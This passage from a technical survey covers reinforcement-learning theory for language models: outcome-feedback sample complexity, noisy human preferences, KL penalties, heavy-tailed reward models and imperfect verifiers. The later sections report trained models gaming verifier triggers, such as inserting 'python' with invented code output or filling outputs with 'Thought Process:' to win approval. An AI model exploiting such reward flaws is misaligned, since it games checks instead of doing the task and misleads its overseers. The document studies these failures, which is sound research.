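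Ren and Xie's algorithm alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In the evaluation step, it chooses rewards and values that fit the labels and the Bellman equation while making the policy look as poor as possible relative to the one that collected the data. It then shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated values. About H⁴ C_sa/ε² trajectories suffice, where C_sa measures coverage of the best policy. They also prove that some problems with C_sa of at most 2 require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, so no algorithm can improve on this power of H in general. With pairwise comparisons instead of numerical labels, the leading term has the same form, but with added constants that grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

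On a common scale, the sufficient numbers of trajectories compare as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Result | Largest total in the paper | Rate as stated | Rate when totals are at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, online, known transitions | H | S²A²H²/ε² | S²A²/ε² |
| Jia and colleagues, offline, exact totals | 1 | H³C_sa/ε² | H³C_sa/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues, online | 1 | H³C_cov d/ε² | H³C_cov d/ε² |
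| Ren and Xie, offline, noisy totals | H | H⁴C_sa/ε² | H²C_sa/ε² |

The H⁴ dependence is better than the H³ of Jia and colleagues by a factor of H when both are put on the same scale, even though its exponent is larger. Part of the improvement comes from a sharper change-of-measure inequality, which has a factor of H where the earlier one had H³.

The hard problem behind the lower bound has one state per step and two actions. At each step, the right action, which is hidden from the learner, has a mean reward of (1 + Δ)/2, and the wrong one has a mean reward of (1 − Δ)/2. Each action in the data is chosen by a coin flip. The label equals H with probability equal to the total reward divided by H, and 0 otherwise.

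A rough calculation explains the fourth power. An average loss of ε over H steps corresponds to a gap Δ of about ε/H at each step. One right choice raises the total by Δ, and so raises the probability of the high label by only Δ/H, or ε/H². Detecting a difference of size q between two probabilities takes on the order of 1/q² trials, which here gives H⁴/ε². If the learner instead saw a noisy 0/1 reward at each step, it would need to detect a difference of ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² trajectories.

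Ren and Xie conclude that outcome feedback requires H times as many samples as step rewards, because they compare their rate with a known lower bound of H³/ε² for step rewards across all problems. This comparison is valid only if some step-reward learner attains the bound. In their own hard problem, the rough calculation gives a factor of H². Many of the extra samples are also needed because the label is noisy. With exact totals, the learner could find all the hidden actions by solving about H linear equations.

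Treating prefixes as states does not weaken the lower bound, since the learner already saw every action. It does loosen the upper bound, because C_sa rises from 2 to 2^H. The problem itself is no harder, though, and a bandit learner whose features record the action at each position could still solve it with a polynomial number of trajectories. The problem is tractable because rewards are assumed to add up position by position, and a theorist can make that assumption under either description.

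### A lock that opens only if every digit is right

When success requires every step to succeed, so that the outcome is a product of step rewards, an offline learner may need a number of trajectories exponential in H. Ren and Xie prove this with an example that works like a combination lock.

The toy problem extends to a hidden code of H binary digits, θ_1 to θ_H. At step h the learner enters a digit and earns a step reward of 1 if it equals θ_h, and 0 otherwise. The recorded outcome is 1 only if all H digits are right. The digits in the data were chosen by fair coin flips, so C_sa is 2 and C_traj is 2^H.

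Fix two different codes. A dataset looks the same under both unless one of its n trajectories happens to match one of the codes, and the probability of that is at most n × 2^(1−H). When the datasets look the same, the learner must act the same way in both cases, so it is wrong about at least one code. Being wrong is costly. If the digit it most often enters at some step is not the right one, it opens the lock at most half the time, while the best policy always opens it. Standard statistical reasoning turns this into a bound on the expected shortfall for the least favourable code:

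shortfall ≥ (1/4) × (1 − n × 2^(1−H))

With at most 2^(H−2) trajectories, the shortfall is at least 1/8. For a 20-digit lock, the amount of data needed depends on the feedback.

| Feedback on each trajectory | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|
| A 0/1 reward for every digit | 1 |
| The number of correct digits | about 20 |
| Whether all the digits are correct | more than 262,144 |

Suppose a learner has to find the binary code that opens a lock. If each digit is rewarded separately, a single trajectory is enough, because a wrong digit reveals the right one. If the reward is the number of correct digits, each trajectory gives one linear equation in the code's digits. If the learner sees only whether the lock opened, a failed attempt rules out only the code just tried. Collecting fresh data does not remove this problem, since an online learner with the same feedback also has to guess codes until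 one works.

When states are prefixes, this lower bound still requires the same number of trajectories. However, C_sa rises to 2^H, so the result no longer shows that good state-action coverage can be insufficient. Its setting is also the closest to a correctness check on a long argument, to the extent that such a check requires every step to be valid.

Ren and Xie identify a class of outcome rules under which learning does not require exponentially many trajectories. Their main condition limits a coefficient κ, which is the largest ratio, over all pairs of candidate reward functions, of the squared difference in their step rewards to the squared difference in their outcomes. For the 20-digit lock, κ is about 10 million, because two codes that differ in every digit produce different outcomes on only two of the 2^20 possible trajectories. If the outcome is the number of correct digits, κ is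 1. A second coefficient measures how much information about a step's reward remains after a Bellman update. Under the product rule, the update multiplies a step's reward by the chance that all later steps succeed, so the reward has almost no effect on the result when that chance is small. If both coefficients are moderate and the outcome rule has a suitable recursive form, a polynomial number of trajectories is enough.

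For language models, that guarantee requires a restricted class of step rewards. If two functions in the class give the same final scores but divide them differently among the tokens, κ is infinite. An unrestricted class of rewards on prefixes always contains such pairs. The guarantee also depends on C_sa, which equals trajectory coverage when states are prefixes.

The lock is hard partly because the data come from coin flips. If they came instead from a model that enters each digit correctly 90% of the time, about 12% of attempts would open a 20-digit lock, and C_traj would fall from about a million to about 8.

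## Noise in rewards learned from human preferences

A human judge who compares the same two answers twice may choose differently the second time. Theorists model this inconsistency as noise in the reward. But "noise" covers several problems, and collecting more labels solves only some of them.

### What the usual assumptions cover

One person's choices vary at random from day to day. Different people also disagree in stable ways, as when one reader always prefers short answers and another prefers long ones. A fitted reward model can also be wrong on average, perhaps because judges keep missing the same kind of factual error. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove this systematic error.

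For ratings, theorists usually assume that a score equals r(x, y) plus noise that averages zero for every prompt and response. They also require the noise to be bounded or to have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For comparisons, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula. Both assumptions describe random variation, and the rating assumption also covers disagreement between people if a randomly chosen person gives each rating and r is the population's average rating.

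The Bradley-Terry formula can fail to fit preferences when judges disagree. Suppose half the judges follow the formula with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for three answers, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random. The first answer then beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. The formula predicts from these figures that the first beats the third 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. Disagreement can even produce a cycle that no single reward function can represent, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

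*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allows for such cycles by giving every pair of answers its own preference probability. The goal is then to find the equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which each maximizes the probability that its answer is preferred, minus a KL penalty.

Neither assumption covers systematic error. The theorems rule it out by assuming that the labels follow the true reward function and that this function is among the learner's candidates.

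### Human ratings of machine translation

Researchers in machine translation measured these kinds of noise before chatbots made preference training common. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) collected judgments of 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen students rated single translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between two translations of the same sentence. Some items appeared twice to check whether raters agreed with themselves as well as with one another. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

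| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement of raters with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point ratings, standardised for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Raters agreed with themselves more than with one another, so random variation was not the only source of noise. Standardising each person's scores reduced the disagreement, which suggests that some of it came from some raters scoring more harshly than others. Comparisons looked more repeatable than ratings, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant.

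The team then fitted reward models to the judgments and used them to train a translation system. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation.

| Feedback used in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| Human ratings of the 800 translations, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to human pairwise choices | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to human five-point ratings | 28.1 |
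| Reward model fitted to automatic scores of the same translations | 28.2 |
| Automatic scores for every new translation | 32.5 |

Replacing human ratings with noise-free automatic scores gained only 0.1 points, while scoring every new translation gained more than 4. In this experiment, the small number of rated translations mattered much more than the noise in the ratings. However, the reward models also trained on about 90,000 automatically scored translations from other domains, which probably reduced the effect of noise in the human ratings. An earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of an online shop failed, and its researchers blamed unreliable ratings.

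Nguyen and colleagues had studied the same question in 2017 by adding artificial noise to automatic scores. They matched the size of the noise to the variation in crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations, each rated by several workers. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80. Noise of this size reduced the gain from training by about 30%, while noise with about a fifth of that variance did not reduce it.

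Coarse ratings did less damage. Six or more rating levels worked as well as a continuous scale, and even two levels improved the system. The team also simulated harsh raters by raising each score, between 0 and 1, to a power. This distorts the scores systematically but keeps the translations in the right order. Only the harshest setting, the fourth power, substantially reduced the gain, by 35% for Chinese-to-English translation.

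### What comparisons can reveal

Even unlimited comparisons leave part of the reward function undetermined. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between two rewards:

log( P(y preferred to y′ | x) / P(y′ preferred to y | x) ) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Enough comparisons therefore determine the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt, but not an offset b(x) shared by all responses to that prompt. A developer can't tell from comparisons whether the responses to a prompt are all excellent or all useless, or whether the best response to one prompt is better than the best response to another.

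The regularised optimum does not depend on this offset. Suppose judges in the two-token toy problem choose ba over bb 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1, so the reward gap is 1. With exp(1/β) = 3, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of ba over bb by 3, as it did when a verifier supplied the rewards.

The scale of the learned rewards depends on how consistently the judges choose. If a less careful group responds only half as strongly to each difference in quality, the fitted reward gaps are half as large. Training on these rewards with the same penalty weight β has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and doubling β. So even purely random inconsistency changes the target policy unless the developer adjusts β.

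### Why large reward gaps are hard to measure

If a judge picks the better response with probability p, the variance of a single choice is p(1 − p). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is also the rate at which p changes with the reward gap. As p approaches 1, the choices become less noisy but also less sensitive to the gap. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

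| Reward gap | Better response wins | Variance of one choice | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

When two responses differ in reward by 5, the weaker one wins about four times in 600 comparisons, and the estimate of that difference depends almost entirely on those four upsets. Each extra unit of difference makes upsets about e (2.72) times rarer. This is why guarantees for learning from comparisons often contain a factor of e^B, where B is the range of possible rewards. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives a corresponding factor of only B² for direct ratings, which is 100 instead of about 22,000 when B = 10.

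How much noise in the judges' choices matters depends on which responses they compare. Suppose two good answers have rewards 5 and 6 units higher than a weak one. They win 99.3% and 99.8% of their comparisons with the weak answer, so telling the two good answers apart takes about 2,000 comparisons of each. If judges compare the good answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

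In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into an algorithm called SE-POPO. It compares new responses with those of a fixed opponent policy, and periodically replaces the opponent with a better one. The number of comparisons it needs grows as R⁷/ε² instead of exponentially in R, where R is the reward range and ε is the permitted shortfall. This was the first polynomial guarantee of its kind, but ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 22.

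SE-POPO's gain in experiments was modest. Starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the method achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for repeated rounds of DPO. When the preference model used in training judged responses to held-out prompts, the three methods differed by at most one percentage point.

### Faster learning with a KL penalty

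Without a penalty, getting within ε of the best policy generally takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Zhao and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can reduce this to 1/ε. Their algorithm samples responses from the reference model, fits a reward function to the scores, and computes the regularised optimum for the fitted function. It then samples from this new policy and fits the reward function again to all the data. For a fixed reward range, the number of samples it needs is of order

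( D²/β² + 1/(βε) ) × log N

where N measures the number of candidate reward functions and D² measures coverage. With comparisons in place of ratings, the same bound holds with the additional factor e^B.

The coverage condition requires that, for any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference at any one response be at most D² times their average squared difference over the reference model's responses. It fails badly if two candidates assign the same rewards to everything the reference model usually writes but different rewards to a rare response. If two candidates differ only on one response that has a probability of one in a billion, D² is at least a billion. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, D² can be as small as order d, provided the reference model's responses vary enough in those features. When the data are comparisons, the condition ignores differences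 between candidates that are the same for every response to a prompt, since comparisons cannot reveal them.

They also proved a lower bound. For β below 1/4 and small enough ε, some problems require at least the smaller of log N/(βε) and log N/ε² samples, up to a constant. The faster rate therefore helps only when ε is smaller than β. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, 1/(βε) is 10,000 and 1/ε² is a million. With the Tülu 3 penalty, equivalent to β = 0.005 on a 0/1 reward, the faster rate doesn't reduce the number of samples needed until ε is below 0.005. The coverage term D²/β² is then 40,000 × D², which can exceed that reduction.

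A later result removes the coverage condition. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to the estimated reward of responses about which the learner is uncertain. The total regret over T rounds is at most of order

(1/β) × d_R × log(N T/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d_R is the eluder dimension, which measures how much new responses can still surprise a learner after it has fitted all the earlier ones. Earlier analyses gave regret of order √T. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 but log T is only about 14.

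Wu and colleagues obtained logarithmic regret from comparisons alone, without a bonus, for both Bradley-Terry preferences and more general preferences that allow cycles. Their bound depends on exp(1/β) instead of 1/β, so, like the earlier guarantee for greedy sampling from ratings, it is useful only when the penalty is strong.

### Why the penalty helps, and what it costs

Without a penalty, the learner picks the response with the highest fitted reward, even if another response has a higher true reward. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.1, an error slightly larger than 0.1 in the fitted reward can reverse their order, and the learner then loses 0.1 in true reward. The loss can therefore be about as large as the error, which shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, so getting the loss below ε takes about 1/ε² samples.

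With a penalty, a small error shifts the probabilities slightly instead of switching from one response to another. The regularised objective is flat at its maximum, so a small shift costs very little. Earlier, the shortfall of a policy π came out as β KL(π, π*). For small errors, this is approximately

shortfall ≈ Var(Δ) / (2β)

where the variance is over responses drawn from π*. Squared errors shrink like 1/n, so the shortfall does too. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and costs nothing, which again makes the missing offset b(x) harmless.

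In the toy problem with exp(1/β) = 3, suppose the learner estimates the reward for ba as 0.9 instead of 1. It then chooses ba 47.3% of the time instead of 50%, and its shortfall is 0.0014. Halving the error to 0.05 cuts the shortfall to 0.0003, about a quarter as much.

But the same example shows that a small shortfall in the regularised objective J can accompany a larger loss of reward. The policy's accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, while J fell by only 0.0014, because the policy stayed closer to the reference model and the smaller KL penalty offset most of the lost reward.

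A developer who cares only about reward also has to reduce β. If the reference model gives the best responses a total probability of p, the expected reward of π* is at most β log(1/p) below the maximum. Reducing this gap to ε requires β of about ε/log(1/p). The sample count 1/(βε) then becomes log(1/p)/ε², so the advantage of the faster rate disappears. The theorem explains why a policy that stays near the reference model is easier to learn, but it does not show that finding the best answer takes fewer samples.

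### When the fitted reward is systematically wrong

All these guarantees require labels that follow the true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "reward misspecification" for a training reward that ranks responses differently from the true objective. In that case, more samples only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers.

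| Answer | Reference probability | True acceptability | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The fitted reward ranks the two common answers correctly but slightly overrates the rare bad one, answer 3. The reference model's average acceptability is 0.74. The formula for π* with β = 0.05 raises it to 0.86, mostly by moving probability from answer 2 to answer 1. With β = 0.005, the policy gives answer 3 a probability of about 69%, and average acceptability falls to 0.55. In this example, a moderate penalty gives better results than a weak penalty or no training.

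Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty does not always offer this protection. They model the fitted reward as the true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the fitted reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target on average while staying within the limit.

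The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally gives a response with an enormous fitted reward. Suppose the reference model's reward has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability exp(−√t). Raising the probability of a reward above 10,000 to one in a thousand increases the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.09. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 gives about the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.01. If the tail were light, with probability exp(−t), the first change would have a KL divergence of about 10.

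When the true utility is light-tailed and the extreme rewards come from error, the utility of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also proved that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true utility without limit. They think independence probably fails in practice, and that this may explain why optimising light-tailed reward models can still make answers worse.

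The negative result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training leads to them. It also strictly requires unbounded rewards, and a model with a length limit has only finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded. The result still matters in practice if some of those responses have extremely high fitted rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average reward by at most 0.1.

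The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger one, with seven billion parameters, gave rewards that looked light-tailed on 16,000 responses written by a Llama model. It was unclear whether its rewards for random token sequences were heavy-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would raise the average reward much at a low KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average by 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35. The researchers could not search every sequence, so more extreme ones may exist.

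Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond by changing the penalty. They use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(π, π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) × log E[ (π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))^(α−1) ]

with the average over responses from π. As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence, but for larger α it puts much more weight on responses that π makes far more likely than π_ref does. In the example with the exp(−√t) tail, the first change has a KL divergence of 0.09 but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 86.

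A limit on the Rényi divergence also provably limits how far training can raise the average fitted reward, provided the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0, up to scaling. This condition covers many heavy tails but not those that fall like a power of t. The bound applies to the fitted reward and does not guarantee that true utility improves.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards raised to powers as high as 10, which made the tails artificially heavy. They do not claim that ordinary reward models have such heavy tails. With the KL penalty, rising training rewards did not reliably bring higher scores from a stronger reward model, which stood in for human judgment. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the two rose together more consistently.

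*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model so that it does not overrate unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while those trained on the pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty.

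## Noise in rewards from correctness checks

Theorems about noisy ratings assume that the errors average zero for every response. Errors in a 0/1 check cannot average zero, because they can only raise the score of a wrong response or lower the score of a correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key contains 1/3. A short list of unit tests can make the opposite error and accept a program that fails on inputs the tests don't cover.

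### Two error rates and one number

The false-positive rate, FP, is the probability that the verifier gives a wrong response a 1. The false-negative rate, FN, is the probability that it gives a correct response a 0. Suppose for now that an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Write r for the true reward and s for the observed score. The average of s is FP for a wrong response and 1 − FN for a correct one, so

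E[ s | r ] = FP + J r, where J = 1 − FP − FN

J is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than right ones.

Substituting this into the REINFORCE gradient gives

E[ s ∇log π ] = FP × E[ ∇log π ] + J × E[ r ∇log π ]

The first term is zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The noise therefore multiplies the expected gradient by J, so the gradient is zero in expectation when J = 0 and reverses direction when J is negative.

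If J is positive, the average update favours correct responses even when most rewards go to wrong ones. For example, if FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, then J = 0.5. With a model that is right 5% of the time, about 84% of the responses the verifier accepts are wrong, but a correct response still has a 0.7 probability of being rewarded, compared with 0.2 for a wrong one.

In the two-token toy problem, these error rates halve the expected gradient for the first token, from 0.125 to 0.0625. With the average score as the baseline, the variance of a single-sample estimate rises from 0.031 to 0.051. Estimating the gradient with the same relative precision therefore takes about 6.5 times as many samples.

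With a KL penalty, noise also changes the target. The objective becomes

FP + J E[r] − β KL = FP + J ( E[r] − (β/J) KL )

For positive J, this has the same optimum as a perfect verifier with the penalty β/J. In the toy problem with exp(1/β) = 3, the weight on the correct response ba falls from 3 to √3. Its probability at the optimum is then 0.37 instead of 0.5, and longer training cannot close that gap. The change hardly matters when the penalty is tiny. At β = 0.005, the weight falls from exp(200) to exp(100), but the optimal policy still produces the correct response almost every time.

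In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for repeated GRPO updates with a KL penalty. If J is positive, the model's accuracy stays above the reference model's but settles below what it would reach with clean rewards.

### Does noise change the rate of learning or its fate?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the effect of noise through a training run. They group the responses to a prompt into modes, such as recurring solution methods, and treat each mode as one arm of a bandit. Every mode is either right or wrong. If p is the total probability of the wrong modes, then for GRPO with small steps and no KL penalty

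dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)² × C

Here η is the learning rate, and GRPO divides by σ, the standard deviation of the observed scores. C is the chance that two correct responses use the same mode plus the chance that two wrong ones do. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice because it limits both the update to the log-odds and the effect of the log-odds on p.

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that when J is positive, noise slows learning without changing where it ends. The same equations predict a loss of variety, because the correct mode that starts with the highest probability eventually displaces the others.

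They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, but their late-stage formulas imply a larger slowdown when there are false negatives. The error rate then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t². Cutting a small error rate by a factor of 100 therefore requires increasing the training time by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs and flipped the unit-test verdicts at random. Each run used 10,239 problems, eight responses per problem and 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

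| J | FP | FN | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 matches the theory, but the speed of the collapse does not. At the starting accuracy, the magnitude of J/σ for J = −0.1 is about one-fifteenth of that for a perfect verifier, yet the model lost nearly all its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew until they hit the length limit and automatically scored 0, which would have lowered J further. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually match the clean one's accuracy.

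*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation closes the accuracy gap. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, injected errors at controlled rates and increased the number of responses per prompt. The gap persisted, and extra responses brought sharply diminishing returns. This is evidence against sampling more responses to compensate for a poor verifier, but weaker evidence against the theory, which predicts recovery from more training steps. More responses per prompt make each step less noisy but leave the average step unchanged.

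False positives did more damage than false negatives in the Python experiment, but less on GSM8K. The formula from Rad and colleagues may explain the difference. Learning is faster when σ is smaller. At a given J, σ is smaller with only false negatives if accuracy is below 50%, and with only false positives if it is above 50%. At 12.8% accuracy and J = 0.3, learning should initially be about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. GSM8K problems are fairly easy, so those models may have spent more of their training above 50%.

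### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both rates can remove the bias by solving FP + J r for r:

ŝ = (s − FP)/J

Suppose a checker accepts 20% of wrong responses (FP = 0.2) and rejects 30% of correct ones (FN = 0.3). The backward correction, as Cai and colleagues call it, gives an accepted response a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one −0.4. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 for a correct response and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for a wrong one.

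The correction restores the size of the gradient but also magnifies its noise, so it does not recover any lost information. If J is the same for every prompt and there is no KL penalty, the correction is equivalent to raising the learning rate. With a KL penalty, it also restores the intended β, so the optimum for ba in the toy problem returns to 0.5.

Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which reweights the terms of the gradient and needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It gives accepted responses a weight of FN and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − FN). These weights have the required property because they average 0 for correct responses and −J for wrong ones, whatever the false-positive rate is. In plain REINFORCE, they equal the observed score minus (1 − FN), so the correction is equivalent to using 1 − FN as the baseline. A small language model helps estimate FN during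 training by rechecking some of the responses that the rule-based verifier rejected.

GRPO needs a further adjustment because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels any rescaling of them. El Mansouri and colleagues replace that standard deviation with an estimate of its value under clean rewards. They ran most of their tests on Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. With artificial noise, accuracy on GSM8K was as follows:

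| Model | FP, FN | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2, 0.3 | 74.3% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.2, 0.3 | 65.7% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

In one case the corrected run beat the run with clean rewards. Removing bias cannot explain this, and El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser. Some of the damage in the uncorrected runs may come from the training setup. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that these runs left out ratio clipping, GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. A short run with clipping restored and no correction scored about six points higher.

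Developers have to measure the error rates of real reward models. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494, and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers. One reward model accepted 2% of the altered answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the same Llama model improved only from 8.6% to 8.7%. Altered answers may also be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes, in which case the method underestimates the false-positive rate in training.

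Both methods use average error rates and assume that errors are otherwise random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang in which the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give. The forward correction failed there even with the true noise rates.

### When errors depend on what the response contains

Suppose the toy verifier correctly accepts ba but also always accepts the wrong response aa. Under the starting model, 0.10 of the 0.75 probability on wrong responses goes to aa, so FP is 0.13, FN is 0 and J is 0.87. Because aa and ba earn the same reward, the regularised optimum keeps their probabilities in the original ratio of 0.10 to 0.25. As β approaches 0, the model answers ba 71% of the time and aa 29% of the time, whereas by the earlier analysis it should almost always be correct under such a weak penalty. The verifier accepts all the remaining errors,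 so FP rises to 1 and J falls to 0.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call verifier errors random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the content. They injected both kinds while training models to add and subtract decimals. Random errors at moderate rates mostly delayed learning. A verifier that rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the mark.

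Systematic false positives did lasting damage. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean verifier, but levelled off at 64.3% when the verifier also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". A response can open with "Certainly!" and still calculate correctly, but to include "python", the models learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output, which replaced the arithmetic.

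The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. The "python" run collapsed although the verifier made very few false positives at the start. In another comparison, accepting wrong answers on only one side of the true value caused a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau, despite the higher error rate. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it gave a response. A trigger that produced the undeserved reward only half the time was not worth exploiting.

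A language model used as a verifier can have such triggers without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which the judge tended to approve responses that merely opened like reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the outputs from the model being trained consisted of "Thought Process:".

### Errors shared by responses to the same prompt

GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, and averaging over the group should dilute the effect of a single grading error. Averaging helps less when the checker makes the same error on many responses. For example, a string comparison may reject eight correct responses that all write the answer as an unusual fraction.

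Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors within a group, using 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. For estimating an average error rate, eight responses with that correlation give about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

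Differences between prompts could produce such a figure even if the errors within each prompt were independent. If a verifier errs on 80% of the responses to half the prompts and never on the rest, the correlation across all prompts is 0.67. Xin acknowledges that prompt difficulty may explain part of the result. In that case, the gradient formula still holds for each prompt with its own J, but an average J doesn't show which prompts the verifier is useless or misleading on.

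When the verifier wrongly rejects every response in a group, all the scores are 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. These errors waste samples but don't push the model in a wrong direction. Xin also compared four rule-based verifiers on the same responses. For any two of them, at most 0.83% of groups contained a response that one verifier's scores would reinforce and the other's would discourage. Because the verifiers are similar programs, they can share mistakes that this figure doesn't measure.

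Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with correlated noise, in which every response to an affected question received an inverted reward. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 with rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. J is −1 on each inverted question, so if each question were a separate bandit, the model would unlearn the correct answers to the inverted ones. The network must therefore have carried over what it learned from the other questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards inverted for only 30% of the questions, although the average J was still 0.4.

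### Natural errors in deployed tests

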